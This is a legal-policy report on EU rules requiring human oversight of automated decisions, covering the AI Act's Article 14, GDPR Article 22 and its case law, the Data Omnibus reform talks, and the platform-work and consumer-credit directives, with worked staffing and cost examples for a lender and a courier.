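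AESIA's guideline is not binding. The agency describes it as introductory help until harmonised standards arrive, and leaves the choice of autonomy level to the deployer. Its recommendation is also hard to reconcile with its acknowledgement that human intervention in every action is often impossible at high volumes. Even so, a firm in Spain that chooses a design with less human involvement should record its reasons, because the agency has published a preference for more.

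### What the draft standard would accept

The draft European standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3, takes a different approach. DIN, the German standards body, published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists three categories of oversight measure:

- retrospective review
- intervention when an alert is triggered
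- continuous monitoring

None of the three is advance approval of each decision. The draft calls for such approval only in its part on remote biometric identification, where one clause covers technically preventing the release of unreviewed matches and another covers keeping the reviewers independent of each other. This matches the permissive reading of Article 14(5) and suggests that the committee does not regard case-by-case approval as the normal form of oversight.

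Other clauses limit how far a provider could take this. One covers how quickly a person would have to act, and another covers cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible. The draft also covers overloaded overseers, testing for automation bias, and limits on the risk that may remain when the provider leaves oversight measures to the deployer. That last clause could restrain providers that want to meet their own duties by writing demanding instructions. Separate requirements cover how a person disregards, overrides and reverses an output, and how the system reaches a safe state.

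The draft standard's headings do not show when retrospective review alone would be enough, which is the main thing a firm planning to automate needs to know. The text may also change before it becomes a harmonised standard. According to *AI trustworthiness framework*, a page on the draft by the EU-funded project StandICT.eu, the standard is mainly for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so it will affect deployers mainly through the instructions they receive. The draft costs at least €105.20 to read. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* called for more openness about how such standards are developed.

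Even with a finished standard, compliance may not be easy to demonstrate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that auditors can check documentation, cybersecurity and accuracy against standards and thresholds, but that these methods are poorly suited to checking whether oversight is effective. For example, confirming that a stop button exists is far easier than confirming that someone would press it at the right moment.

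### A lender with 20,000 applications a month

The choice of reading affects how many staff a business needs. Suppose a lender uses an AI system to score 20,000 loan applications a month from individuals, which is an Annex III use. If a credit officer must check every application and spends six minutes on each, the checks take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 13 full-time staff at 150 hours each.

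In a second design, the system decides most applications by itself. Officers decide the 8% of applications closest to the threshold and check a random sample of the rest, equal to 2% of all applications. That comes to 2,000 files and 200 hours, or slightly more than one full-time post. The system decides the other 18,000 applications without human review.

| Source | View of the second design |
|---|---|
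| Baum and Laux | Can be genuine oversight if trained staff monitor the system and are able to intervene |
| Wojdyło | Acceptable if the lender can reverse wrong decisions; otherwise an officer must see each file first |
| AESIA | Not the recommended design; an officer should validate every decision |
| DIN (draft standard) | Resembles alert-triggered intervention plus retrospective review; the conditions depend on the final text |

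Under the permissive reading, the second design is lawful only if, besides processing its 2,000 files, the lender has someone who can open any of the other 18,000, change the result and halt the system. The random sample would leave most errors uncorrected. If the model is wrong in 1% of the 18,400 files outside the borderline group, it makes 184 errors, and a sample of 400 will contain about four of them. These may alert the lender to a fault in the model, but about 180 applicants would still have the wrong decision. The lender therefore also needs a quick way for applicants to ask for a review, and officers with the authority to reverse the outcome.

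On the stricter reading, the lender must work out which errors it can still correct. A refused personal loan is usually easy to reconsider within a week, but a refused mortgage may not be. The lender could have officers review every refusal before sending it. If the system refuses 30% of applications, that means 6,000 files and 600 hours, or four full-time staff. This design costs three times as much as the second one but less than a third as much as checking every application, and it has people review the decisions where a mistake most obviously harms the applicant. It would not catch loans the system grants to people who cannot repay them.

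A less demanding option is to delay the refusals. If the system holds each one for two days and sends it unless an officer objects, the officer can still prevent harm in a particular case. Baum and Laux look at whether a person can step in before the decision takes effect, and treat the length of the delay as unimportant. But the delay helps only if an officer reviews the refusals before they are sent.

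The AI Act does not require any of these designs before December 2027, and after that the provider's instructions may rule out the lighter ones. For now, the lender has to test each design against Article 22 of the GDPR.

### Large teams of AI agents

The lender's calculations become less useful if it replaces the scoring system with a team of AI agents. One agent might collect payslips, another query the credit register, a third assess the application and a fourth write to the applicant, with hundreds of copies working in parallel. The Commission's draft guidelines would treat these linked steps as a single system, so oversight has to cover what the team does as a whole.

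Approving every step would be very expensive. If the agents take 40 actions per application, they take 800,000 actions a month. At 15 seconds each, checking them would take more than 3,300 hours, or about 22 full-time staff, more than it would take to read every file properly. It would also protect applicants poorly, since an officer who approves 40 individually harmless steps may never see that together they lead to an unfair refusal. Article 14 is meant to address risks to people, so it makes more sense to concentrate human review on the actions that affect the applicant.

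Baum and Laux show how one process can combine several oversight arrangements. In their example, a self-driving car changes lanes only after the driver confirms, but chooses its own route unless the driver intervenes. In an emergency it brakes too quickly for anyone to react, though a person can adjust the braking thresholds beforehand. The lender could likewise have an officer approve refusals, let agents collect documents under supervision, and fix in advance which registers they may query.

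*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends matching human involvement to the stakes. People would approve the system and review its overall performance, monitor it for exceptions, and decide individual cases above a certain value or where the person affected is vulnerable. Those monitoring the system need a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and those reviewing it need a record of what the agents did rather than what they predicted. Reviewers could not tell from an ordinary credit model's log of scores that an agent had emailed the wrong applicant.

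Human oversight will probably have to rely heavily on limits set in advance. Baum and Laux suggest that agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to correct them as they go, but that rules about what the agents may do remain workable. The Act's preamble also envisages, where appropriate, constraints that the system cannot override. A lender could deny its agents the technical means to send a refusal or change their own permissions. But such limits are hardly enough by themselves, because Article 14(4) also requires that a person be able to override a particular output and stop the system.

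Stopping a team of agents is harder than stopping a single model. If the team decides ten applications a minute and the overseer needs 20 minutes to notice a fault, the team will have decided 200 applications by then. Some agents may be halfway through a task, so a safe state means the lender knows which letters have gone out and which records have changed. If the lender sends letters only at the end of the day, the overseer can withdraw all 200 decisions before any applicant receives one.

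*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the modern user's role to several older ones, including the pilot who must prevent accidents and the operator who must authorise the use of a weapon. An officer who answers agents' requests for permission all day is acting as the operator and may have little attention left for preventing accidents. Baum and Laux propose that someone outside the process, with the distance the officer lacks, review the overall pattern of decisions. A monitoring agent could help both of them by flagging suspicious actions, but on Wojdyło's reading it cannot replace a person who understands what the team is doing. The Act sets no maximum number of agents per overseer, so the practical limit is how many one person can follow well enough to know when to intervene.

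## When data protection law forbids decisions by machine alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. It already governs automated loan refusals and job rejections. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the EU read the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone objects, although the wording suggests a right that people have to claim. A firm therefore needs a valid exception before it lets software make such decisions alone.

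### What the prohibition covers

The GDPR protects individuals, so Article 22 does not cover decisions about companies. The software does not have to be AI, so the article covers even a simple script that rejects a job applicant for a missing postcode if nobody looks at the case.

The term "decision" is broad, and favourable decisions count too. An approved loan has legal effects because it leads to a contract.

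A decision is solely automated if no person had a meaningful part in it, even if people were involved elsewhere in the process. For example, a manager who set the cut-off score in January took no part in a refusal in June, and neither did an auditor who looked at a sample of refusals in July.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by cancelling a contract or denying a benefit. Whether other effects are "similarly significant" is harder to judge. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention. The main guidance comes from the Article 29 Working Party, the group of data protection authorities that preceded the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). Under its guidelines, revised in February 2018 and later endorsed by the EDPB, the answer depends on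 how strongly a decision affects a person's circumstances or choices, how long the effect lasts, and whether it leads to exclusion or discrimination.

On this test, Article 22 clearly covers the retail chain's hiring tool and the lender's scoring system. Whether it covers card-fraud blocking depends on the consequences for the customer. A payment declined for ten minutes is a nuisance, but a customer who cannot access a month's salary for two weeks has a strong case. A chatbot's refusal of a €20 refund probably has too little effect, although the customer could argue that it denies a contractual right. Matching invoices from companies raises no issue under Article 22.

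Stricter rules apply to sensitive data, such as data on health, religion or trade union membership. A firm may base a solely automated decision on such data only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and must have suitable safeguards in either case. Lenders may overlook that these rules can apply to bank statements, which show payments to clinics and unions.

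### The three exceptions

The first exception covers decisions that are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person. According to the Working Party's guidelines, automation is not necessary if the firm could reach the same goal by other effective and less intrusive means. The Working Party accepts that volume can matter. In its example, an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one post may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones before drawing up a shortlist. The example does not extend to letting the software choose whom to hire. The retail chain could perhaps use this argument for a popular graduate scheme, but hardly for a shop job with 60 applicants.

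The second exception covers decisions authorised by EU or national law, provided that the law protects the people concerned. The preamble gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example. A firm cannot rely on its own policies for this exception, and even a national law is not always a secure basis.

The third exception is explicit consent. The person must expressly state their agreement, must be able to refuse without being penalised, and can withdraw consent later. Consent is a weak basis for automated hiring decisions because few applicants feel free to refuse an employer's terms. It works better where the firm offers a real alternative, such as a decision by an employee at the same price and within a reasonable time.

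A firm that relies on contract or consent must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and ability to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data, including anything new that the person supplies. An employee who only reruns the software does not meet this standard. The GDPR generally gives the firm one month to respond to such a request, which it can extend by two months in complicated cases. That may be too slow for an applicant who needs a mortgage to complete a purchase.

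### When a score is itself the decision

Many firms buy scores from others and make the final decision themselves, so it can be unclear who decides. The Court of Justice dealt with this on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, usually called *SCHUFA*. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked the agency how it had calculated the score. It gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

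The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the lender's final step counted, the agency would escape Article 22, and the lender could not explain a calculation it had never seen.

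A process can therefore fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs the refusal letter, depending on how much the score determines the result. The Court set no percentage, so firms have to work out what "draws strongly" means from their own records. If officers refuse 98% of applicants below a certain score, the score probably determines the result. If they refuse 60% and can explain why they accepted the others, the score is one factor among several.

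The ruling can also affect vendors. A firm that calculates scores for its own purposes and sells them to many customers is in a similar position to SCHUFA. A vendor that only runs software on the retail chain's data and instructions is usually a processor under the GDPR, and the chain remains responsible for the decision. The AI Act assigns roles differently, and the same vendor may be the provider under that law and have most of the duties.

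The case also shows why a national law may be an unreliable basis for automation. Germany had a provision on credit scoring, but the Court seriously doubted that it was compatible with the GDPR and left the German court to examine the question.

### What counts as meaningful human involvement

According to the Working Party's guidelines, human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Under the guidelines, firms should not fabricate involvement, for example by having an employee routinely apply automated profiles without real influence on the result. Firms should also record in their data protection impact assessment who is involved in a decision and at what stage.

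On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similarly demanding standard to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber said that specialised staff had investigated, and a lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not sufficiently explained what the staff knew and were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers personally before the decision.

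In related rulings on the same day, the court applied Article 22 to more routine systems at Uber and Ola, another ride-hailing company. These included systems that allocated rides and calculated the likelihood of fraud. A driver's income depends on hundreds of allocations, even though a single one may matter little. The rulings do not bind courts in other countries, but they are among the most detailed on what a human reviewer has to do.

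The practical difficulty for firms is proving that a person had a real part in the decision. If a credit officer at the lender confirms 240 refusals in an hour, each file gets 15 seconds, which is not enough to read a payslip, let alone weigh it against the score. The lender has a much better case if the officer has six minutes per file, can see the applicant's documents and records the reasons. The share of decisions that officers change is also useful evidence, but it is easy to misread, because an officer who never overturns the system may be rubber-stamping its output, or the system may be right. To tell the two apart, the lender could have another officer assess some of the same files without seeing the score.

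A reviewer's authority to depart from the machine's result can matter more than the time allowed for review. If an officer needs a manager's approval to depart from the score but not to follow it, the arrangement favours following it. So does a bonus that depends on speed. An employer could give its recruiters an hour per applicant and still have a solely automated process if they are not allowed to change the ranking.

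### What the firm has to explain

When a firm makes a solely automated decision covered by Article 22, the GDPR entitles the person affected to know this and to receive meaningful information about the logic involved. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice considered how much the firm must reveal. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her as a credit risk.

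The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data to reach the result. Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because most people would learn little from a complex formula. The company could instead show how far different data would have changed the outcome. A lender might tell an applicant that the system would have approved the loan if her income had been €200 a month higher. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. A firm that buys a scoring model should therefore make sure the vendor will help it explain individual results.

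The AI Act gives people a right to notice in Article 26(11) and a right to an explanation in Article 86. Both also cover decisions in which a person took part. The explanation must set out the system's role and the main elements of the decision. People can ask for it only if they believe the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where EU law does not already give them a right to an explanation.

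| Right | Decisions covered | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information and access under the GDPR | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Binding |
| Notice under Article 26(11) of the AI Act | Decisions that an Annex III system makes or helps to make | Not binding until December 2027 |
| Explanation under Article 86 of the AI Act | Decisions based on an Annex III system's output, with or without a person's involvement | Formally in application, but hard to use before the high-risk classification rules apply |

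Adding a credit officer to the process may therefore take a refusal outside Article 22, but from December 2027 the lender will have to explain the refusal either way. The officer will have to understand the score well enough to describe its role in the decision.

### How Article 22 differs from Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act governs how high-risk systems are designed and supervised, and it requires that a person be able to step in. Article 22 of the GDPR governs individual decisions about people, and whether it applies depends partly on whether a person actually took part in the decision.

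A process can satisfy the AI Act and still breach the GDPR. For example, trained officers might watch the lender's system all day, see an alert when refusals rise, and be able to reverse any decision or stop the system. This may be effective oversight under Article 14, but the system still decides alone in every case that no officer reviews. If the lender has no valid exception, or gives applicants no way to contest a refusal, it breaches Article 22 of the GDPR thousands of times a month.

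A lender can also comply with Article 22 of the GDPR while using a system that falls short of the AI Act. Suppose an experienced officer studies every application and treats the score as one factor among many. No decision is solely automated, so Article 22 does not prohibit the process. But the vendor has not described the groups for which its model is unreliable, built a means of detecting anomalies or provided a safe way to stop the system. Once Article 14 of the AI Act applies, the vendor will breach it, however careful the officer is. The lender may also breach Article 26 if it has not trained the officer to oversee the system.

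The two articles also treat consent differently. An applicant can consent to a solely automated decision but cannot waive the requirement that a high-risk system be open to human oversight. The other oversight duties will also apply regardless of consent.

A lender can comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. It could offer automated decisions by consent, review refusals on request, and have trained staff supervise the system as a whole. Data protection authorities can already impose fines for breaching Article 22 of the GDPR of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. That is more than the AI Act's maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties. People can also claim compensation for damage under the GDPR.

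### The lender that reviews a tenth of its files

In the lender's lighter design, officers decide the 1,600 of its 20,000 monthly applications that are closest to the threshold and check a random sample of 400 others. The system decides the remaining 18,000 alone. The 400 sampled decisions are also solely automated unless officers check them before they go out and can change them.

The contract exception is a weak basis for these decisions under the current guidelines. The lender can hardly claim that human review is impossible when about 13 full-time officers could check every application. It could argue that customers expect an answer within minutes and that the cost of officers would make small loans uneconomic. A regulator might accept this for a €300 loan with an instant decision, but the argument about speed is weaker for a mortgage, which takes weeks to arrange anyway.

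A lender could rely on a general law that authorises automated credit decisions, but it would have to find one with suitable safeguards. Consumer credit rules add their own right to human review, but they do not by themselves give lenders a general permission to automate these decisions.

Explicit consent is the safer basis if the lender is prepared to offer a choice. The application form could ask whether the customer wants an immediate automated decision or an officer's decision within three working days. If 15% of the 20,000 applicants chose an officer, reviewing their 3,000 files would take 300 hours at six minutes each. Officers would have decided some of these anyway as borderline cases, so the extra work would be somewhat less. If the officer's decision took six weeks or cost €50, consent from customers who chose the automated decision would probably not be freely given.

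Whether the lender relies on contract or consent, it must also review decisions on request. The cost depends mainly on how many people ask. Suppose the system refuses 30% of the 18,000 applications, or 5,400, and each review takes 20 minutes because the officer has to read what the applicant has added. At an assumed labour cost of €40 an hour, the monthly figures are as follows.

| Refused applicants who ask for a review | Reviews | Hours | Cost |
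|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 108 | 36 | €1,440 |
| 5% | 270 | 90 | €3,600 |
| 20% | 1,080 | 360 | €14,400 |
| 30% | 1,620 | 540 | €21,600 |

If 5% of refused applicants asked for a review, the reviews would take up a little over half of a full-time post. If an officer instead spent six minutes checking each of the 5,400 refusals before it went out, that would take 540 hours, so review on request takes less time unless at least 30% of refused applicants ask for it. Because fewer requests mean less work, the lender has an incentive to make the right to a review hard to find. Doing so would defeat the purpose of the right and could breach the GDPR's transparency rules. A link in the refusal letter for requesting a review would cost almost nothing and make the lender's position much easier to defend.

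If officers are meaningfully involved in reviewing every refusal before it is issued, the refusals are no longer solely automated and need no exception, a legal advantage that the table does not show. The 12,600 automated approvals still need one, because they too have legal effects. Few customers will complain about an approval, although some may contest a high interest rate or a smaller loan than they asked for. Without an exception, officers would strictly speaking have to take part in all 18,000 decisions, which would require 1,800 hours a month. Data protection authorities would probably concentrate on the refusals, but the lender cannot count on that.

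### The proposed change to the necessity test

The Data Omnibus would make the contract exception easier to use. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 so that it would no longer begin with a person's right. The new text would have allowed firms to take solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects only in the three existing cases. This rewording alone would change little, because such decisions would still be barred in all other cases.

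The change to the contract exception has more practical effect. Under the Commission's wording, a decision could be necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The lender would no longer have to explain why its officers could not make the decision themselves. It would still need to show that the decision was necessary for the contract, which is easy for a credit check and harder for an automated judgement of a customer's lifestyle. The right to human intervention would remain.

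EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, objects that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. The first part is convincing, because for many firms the necessity test is the main legal obstacle to taking people out of such decisions, and the proposal would largely remove it. Whether human intervention becomes a formality depends more on how firms carry out reviews and how strictly authorities check those reviews. Other courts could still apply the standard that the Amsterdam court applied to Uber.

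*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the Data Omnibus weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment. Uber drivers had used requests for access to their data to defend their rights, and the proposal would let firms refuse or charge for some of these requests. According to EDRi, firms could refuse a request because it does not relate exclusively to data protection. An employer could try to use this against a dismissed worker who wants evidence for a court case, which would make it harder for the worker to discover that a decision was solely automated.

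Businesses that support the change see it as a clarification. They argue that Article 22 already permits automation where its conditions are met, and that the mere possibility of using a person should not rule it out. The change would give firms more certainty, since a person could make almost any decision if cost and time did not matter. But under the current test firms must also justify removing people, and the Commission's wording does not replace that requirement.

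In February 2026, two data protection authorities, the EDPB and the EDPS, adopted a joint opinion on whether the wider package would simplify compliance, improve legal certainty and protect fundamental rights. SCL's *EDPB and EDPS issue opinion on Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that they had serious concerns about its proposed changes to the GDPR.

### Where the negotiations stand

The Council moved away from the Commission's text early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (March 2026) welcomed the fact that the member states' first compromise appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. This welcome was premature, at least for the necessity test.

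The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) contains a later draft, dated 22 June 2026. This draft restores the opening words about a person's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, and keeps the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. But its recital 38 still explains that a firm may automate a decision that a person could also take. If several automated methods are equally effective, the firm should use the least intrusive. The lender would therefore compare scoring models with each other, such as one that uses every bank transaction and one that uses only income and existing debts, but would not have to compare them with an officer.

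The same draft would also exempt some firms, such as a craftsman with a small customer list, from the duty to inform people about the use of their data. The exemption would not apply to firms that take solely automated decisions covered by Article 22.

Some supporters of reform think the Council has diluted it too much. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise (Svenskt Näringsliv), says the proposal has taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was cutting back the changes to the law while expanding the recitals, leaving more interpretation to regulators. A recital helps courts interpret an article but cannot override it, so a lender would have a firmer basis for automation if the new necessity test were in Article 22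 itself.

The member states did not adopt the June draft. The Council took it off the agenda after Germany and seven other countries asked for more time, according to AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus*, an update from a Czech industry association. Ambassadors considered another compromise on 7 October and agreed the Council's negotiating position on 21 October. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) identifies the agreed text as document 14756/26. It supersedes the June draft, so the June wording shows how the Council approached Article 22 during the talks, not its final position. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the October text.

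The European Parliament has not yet adopted a position, but its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) says the joint draft largely preserves the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft. Members have since tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online privacy rules, according to the privacy group noyb's *Ranking*, so the joint draft is only a rough guide to what Parliament will support.

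Rudl expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can begin only after that. The EU's heads of government had wanted a deal on all such simplification packages by the end of 2026. The current necessity test will therefore still apply to the lender well into 2027, and perhaps after the high-risk duties begin. Both the current law and the June draft include the right to human review, so the lender is unlikely to waste money by training officers to conduct those reviews.

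## Decisions reserved for people in platform work and consumer credit

Article 22 of the GDPR lets a firm automate an important decision about a person if it has a valid exception, and Article 14 of the AI Act requires only that people be able to oversee a system. Two EU directives with key dates in late 2026 limit automation more explicitly. The Platform Work Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2831) requires a human being to make some decisions about couriers, drivers and other platform workers. The Consumer Credit Directive (Directive (EU) 2023/2225) gives borrowers a right to human intervention if a lender uses automated processing to assess their creditworthiness.

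### Where the two directives apply so far

A directive, unlike a regulation such as the GDPR or the AI Act, binds the member states, which must write it into national law. Until a state does so, a worker or borrower generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. A firm therefore has to check the national law in each country where it operates.

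The Platform Work Directive gives member states until 2 December 2026 to bring their laws into force (EUR-Lex). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, cites a count by the news site EUobserver in which only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia had met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and about ten states had finished consultations or published work plans. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only three states on 1 December, leaving out Lithuania. On either count, most of the roughly 43 million people who work through platforms in the EU do not yet have the directive's full protection.

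Germany is among the member states that missed the deadline. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) reported in November that the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had recently called on the government to present a draft bill. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that unions fear some countries will use the directive's implementation to weaken existing labour laws. Article 26 forbids member states to use the directive as a reason to lower the general level of protection.

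The Consumer Credit Directive required member states to adopt national laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2023), a blog on financial regulation. On 1 October 2026 the European Commission gave Portugal and 15 other states two months to transpose the directive, according to Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026). That suggests that about 11 of the 27 had reported complete laws by then, and some of the 16 may have acted since. Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026) reported that Spain had still not adopted its reform on 20 November 2026.

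As of December 2026, the new rules on platform work fully bind platforms in about four countries, and the credit rules bind lenders in perhaps eleven or more. Article 22 of the GDPR already binds both kinds of firm in every member state. The AI Act's oversight duties will not apply until December 2027.

### What a platform may not leave to software

The Platform Work Directive covers firms that organise paid work by individuals through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor the workers or make decisions about them. Its rules on these systems protect self-employed people as well as employees. They apply to systems that "take or support" decisions that significantly affect workers, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having a manager approve the software's output.

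| Decision about a courier | May software decide? | What the platform owes the courier |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting, suspending or ending the account or contract, or anything equally harmful | No | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; review on request |
| Refusing payment for completed work | Yes, unless the harm is equivalent to a suspension | Written reasons by the day the decision takes effect; review on request |
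| Allocating jobs or setting the pay for them | Yes, unless it amounts to restricting the account | Explanation and review on request |

The rule in the first row, Article 10(5), has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. The directive's preamble also rules out consent as a basis for processing platform workers' data, because few workers can refuse without harming their relationship with the platform.

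The word "restrict" may cause the most disputes. According to the preamble, it covers any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to jobs. If software stops offering evening deliveries to couriers with low ratings, it arguably restricts their accounts, and a person should have made that decision. But every allocation gives a job to one courier and withholds it from others, and the directive is hardly meant to make people allocate each delivery. The directive does not distinguish between choosing a courier for one job and excluding a courier from a whole group of jobs, though that distinction would be sensible.

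Article 10(5) has no exception for emergencies, so even a temporary lock while the platform investigates is a suspension that a person must order. It is less clear whether the rule covers failed identity checks. A platform may compare a courier's selfie with an earlier photo of the same person if data protection law allows it. If the photos do not match and the app will not open, the platform could argue that the software only enforced a login requirement, but a courier who loses a day's work would probably call it a suspension.

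The directive does not specify how long a manager must spend on a case or what they must read. The closest guidance is the Amsterdam court's rulings on Uber and Ola, which required more than symbolic human involvement under the GDPR.

### Who watches the systems

Platforms must also oversee their automated systems and keep track of how individual decisions affect workers. At least every two years, they must evaluate those effects, including on working conditions and equal treatment, and involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, they must act to prevent a repetition and, where appropriate, modify the system or stop using it.

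The platform must have enough staff for this work, and they must have the competence, training and authority to do it, including authority to override automated decisions. Article 10 also protects them from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment, which would probably include a reduced bonus, for carrying out their functions. This protection matters because an overseer who reinstates many couriers or questions a profitable system may be unpopular with the managers who set their pay. The AI Act's rules on overseers contain no comparable protection.

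Data protection authorities enforce these rules as far as they concern personal data. The maximum fine is the same as for a breach of Article 22 of the GDPR.

### One courier's suspended account

Suppose a courier in Estonia works for a food delivery platform, and its software detects two phones using her account on the same evening, a sign that she may be renting it out. Account renting is a known problem, which the directive's preamble links to undeclared work. The software is allowed to flag the case, collect the login records and draft a letter, but not to lock the account. The dates below assume that Estonian law follows the directive closely.

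On 4 January a manager looks at the records and immediately suspends the account. The courier must receive written reasons the same day. She can also speak to a contact person trained and authorised to discuss the case. She explains to them that her phone broke and she borrowed her sister's.

The contact person does not reinstate her, so on 14 January she asks for a review. The platform has two weeks, until 28 January, to send a substantiated written reply. However, Article 11(3) requires a platform to correct a decision that infringes a worker's rights within two weeks of adopting it. On a literal reading, the correction is due on 18 January, ten days before the reply. National laws may resolve this conflict, but until they do, a cautious platform would finish its reviews within days.

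If the platform reopens the account on 18 January and the courier normally earns €90 a day, five days a week, she has lost about €900. Reopening the account does not return that money. Article 11 provides for compensation where correction is impossible, and Article 18 gives her a separate right to redress for infringements, including adequate compensation.

Her position is weaker if she is self-employed and counts as a "business user" under the EU's 2019 regulation on online platforms. Article 11 does not apply in that case, and she has to rely on that regulation's own complaint rules. Article 10 has no such exception, so a manager must still make any decision to suspend her.

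In Berlin, the same courier would have to rely mainly on Article 22 of the GDPR for now. The platform could try to justify an automatic suspension under one of that article's exceptions. Article 10(5) of the directive would remove that option. She might also work for a subcontractor, an arrangement Bronowicka and Kocher examine in German food delivery. The directive requires member states to protect these workers to the same level as those with a direct contract. Otherwise a platform could close an account and leave the subcontractor to deal with the consequences.

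### The borrower's right to human intervention

The Consumer Credit Directive allows software to refuse a loan, provided that the lender also complies with the GDPR, but it lets the applicant bring a person into the process afterwards. It covers most personal loans of up to €100,000 but not mortgages. Under Article 18(8) of the final text on the Council of the EU's website, applicants can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, express their point of view, and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision.

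The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. It therefore covers a refusal by a credit officer who used a score as one factor among many, which Article 22 of the GDPR usually would not cover. As a result, more applicants can ask for a review from the lender with 20,000 applications a month. In the lender's lighter design, the system refuses 5,400 applications. If officers also refuse half of the 1,600 borderline cases, the total rises to 6,200. If 5% of refused applicants ask for a review, the lender would carry out 310 reviews a month instead of 270, which adds about 13 hours of work at 20 minutes per review.

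The consumer credit directive gives borrowers less protection than platform workers have in two respects. It sets no deadline for the review, so the GDPR's general one-month limit is the nearest guide. The directive also does not protect the reviewing officer from dismissal.

### One refused loan

An applicant in a country that has transposed the consumer credit directive asks a lender for €6,000 to buy a used car. The lender's system finds an unpaid phone bill in a credit database and refuses the loan within a minute. Because no person took part in the decision, the lender also needs an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR, such as the applicant's explicit consent.

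The lender must tell her about the refusal without delay. It must state that the assessment used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how she can contest the decision. If the database entry was the reason for the refusal, the lender must tell her, free of charge, the result of the search, which database it consulted and what categories of data it considered. Where relevant, it must refer her to debt advice.

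She asks for a review and sends proof that she paid the bill last year. An officer corrects the record, reassesses her income and expenses, and approves the loan. Article 18(6) allows credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to meet the obligations, so the officer could not have approved it out of sympathy. The preamble adds that a review need not end in a loan, so an applicant with a correct but poor record may gain only a better explanation.

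If she had not asked, nobody would have noticed the error. If 5% of refused applicants asked, 5,130 of the lender's 5,400 automatic refusals would stand without anyone looking at them. In a country without the new rules, she would have to rely on the GDPR, and her rights would depend much more on whether an officer had taken part in the refusal.

### Three ways to require a person

The courier's suspension and the loan refusal illustrate two legal techniques, and the AI Act supplies another.

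| Technique | Example | What drives the workload |
|---|---|---|
| A person must decide | Suspending a courier's account | Number of suspensions |
| A person must review on request | Refusing a consumer loan | Number of applicants who ask |
| A person must be able to supervise | Running a CV-ranking tool under Article 14 of the AI Act, from December 2027 | Hours the system runs, and how much one person can follow |

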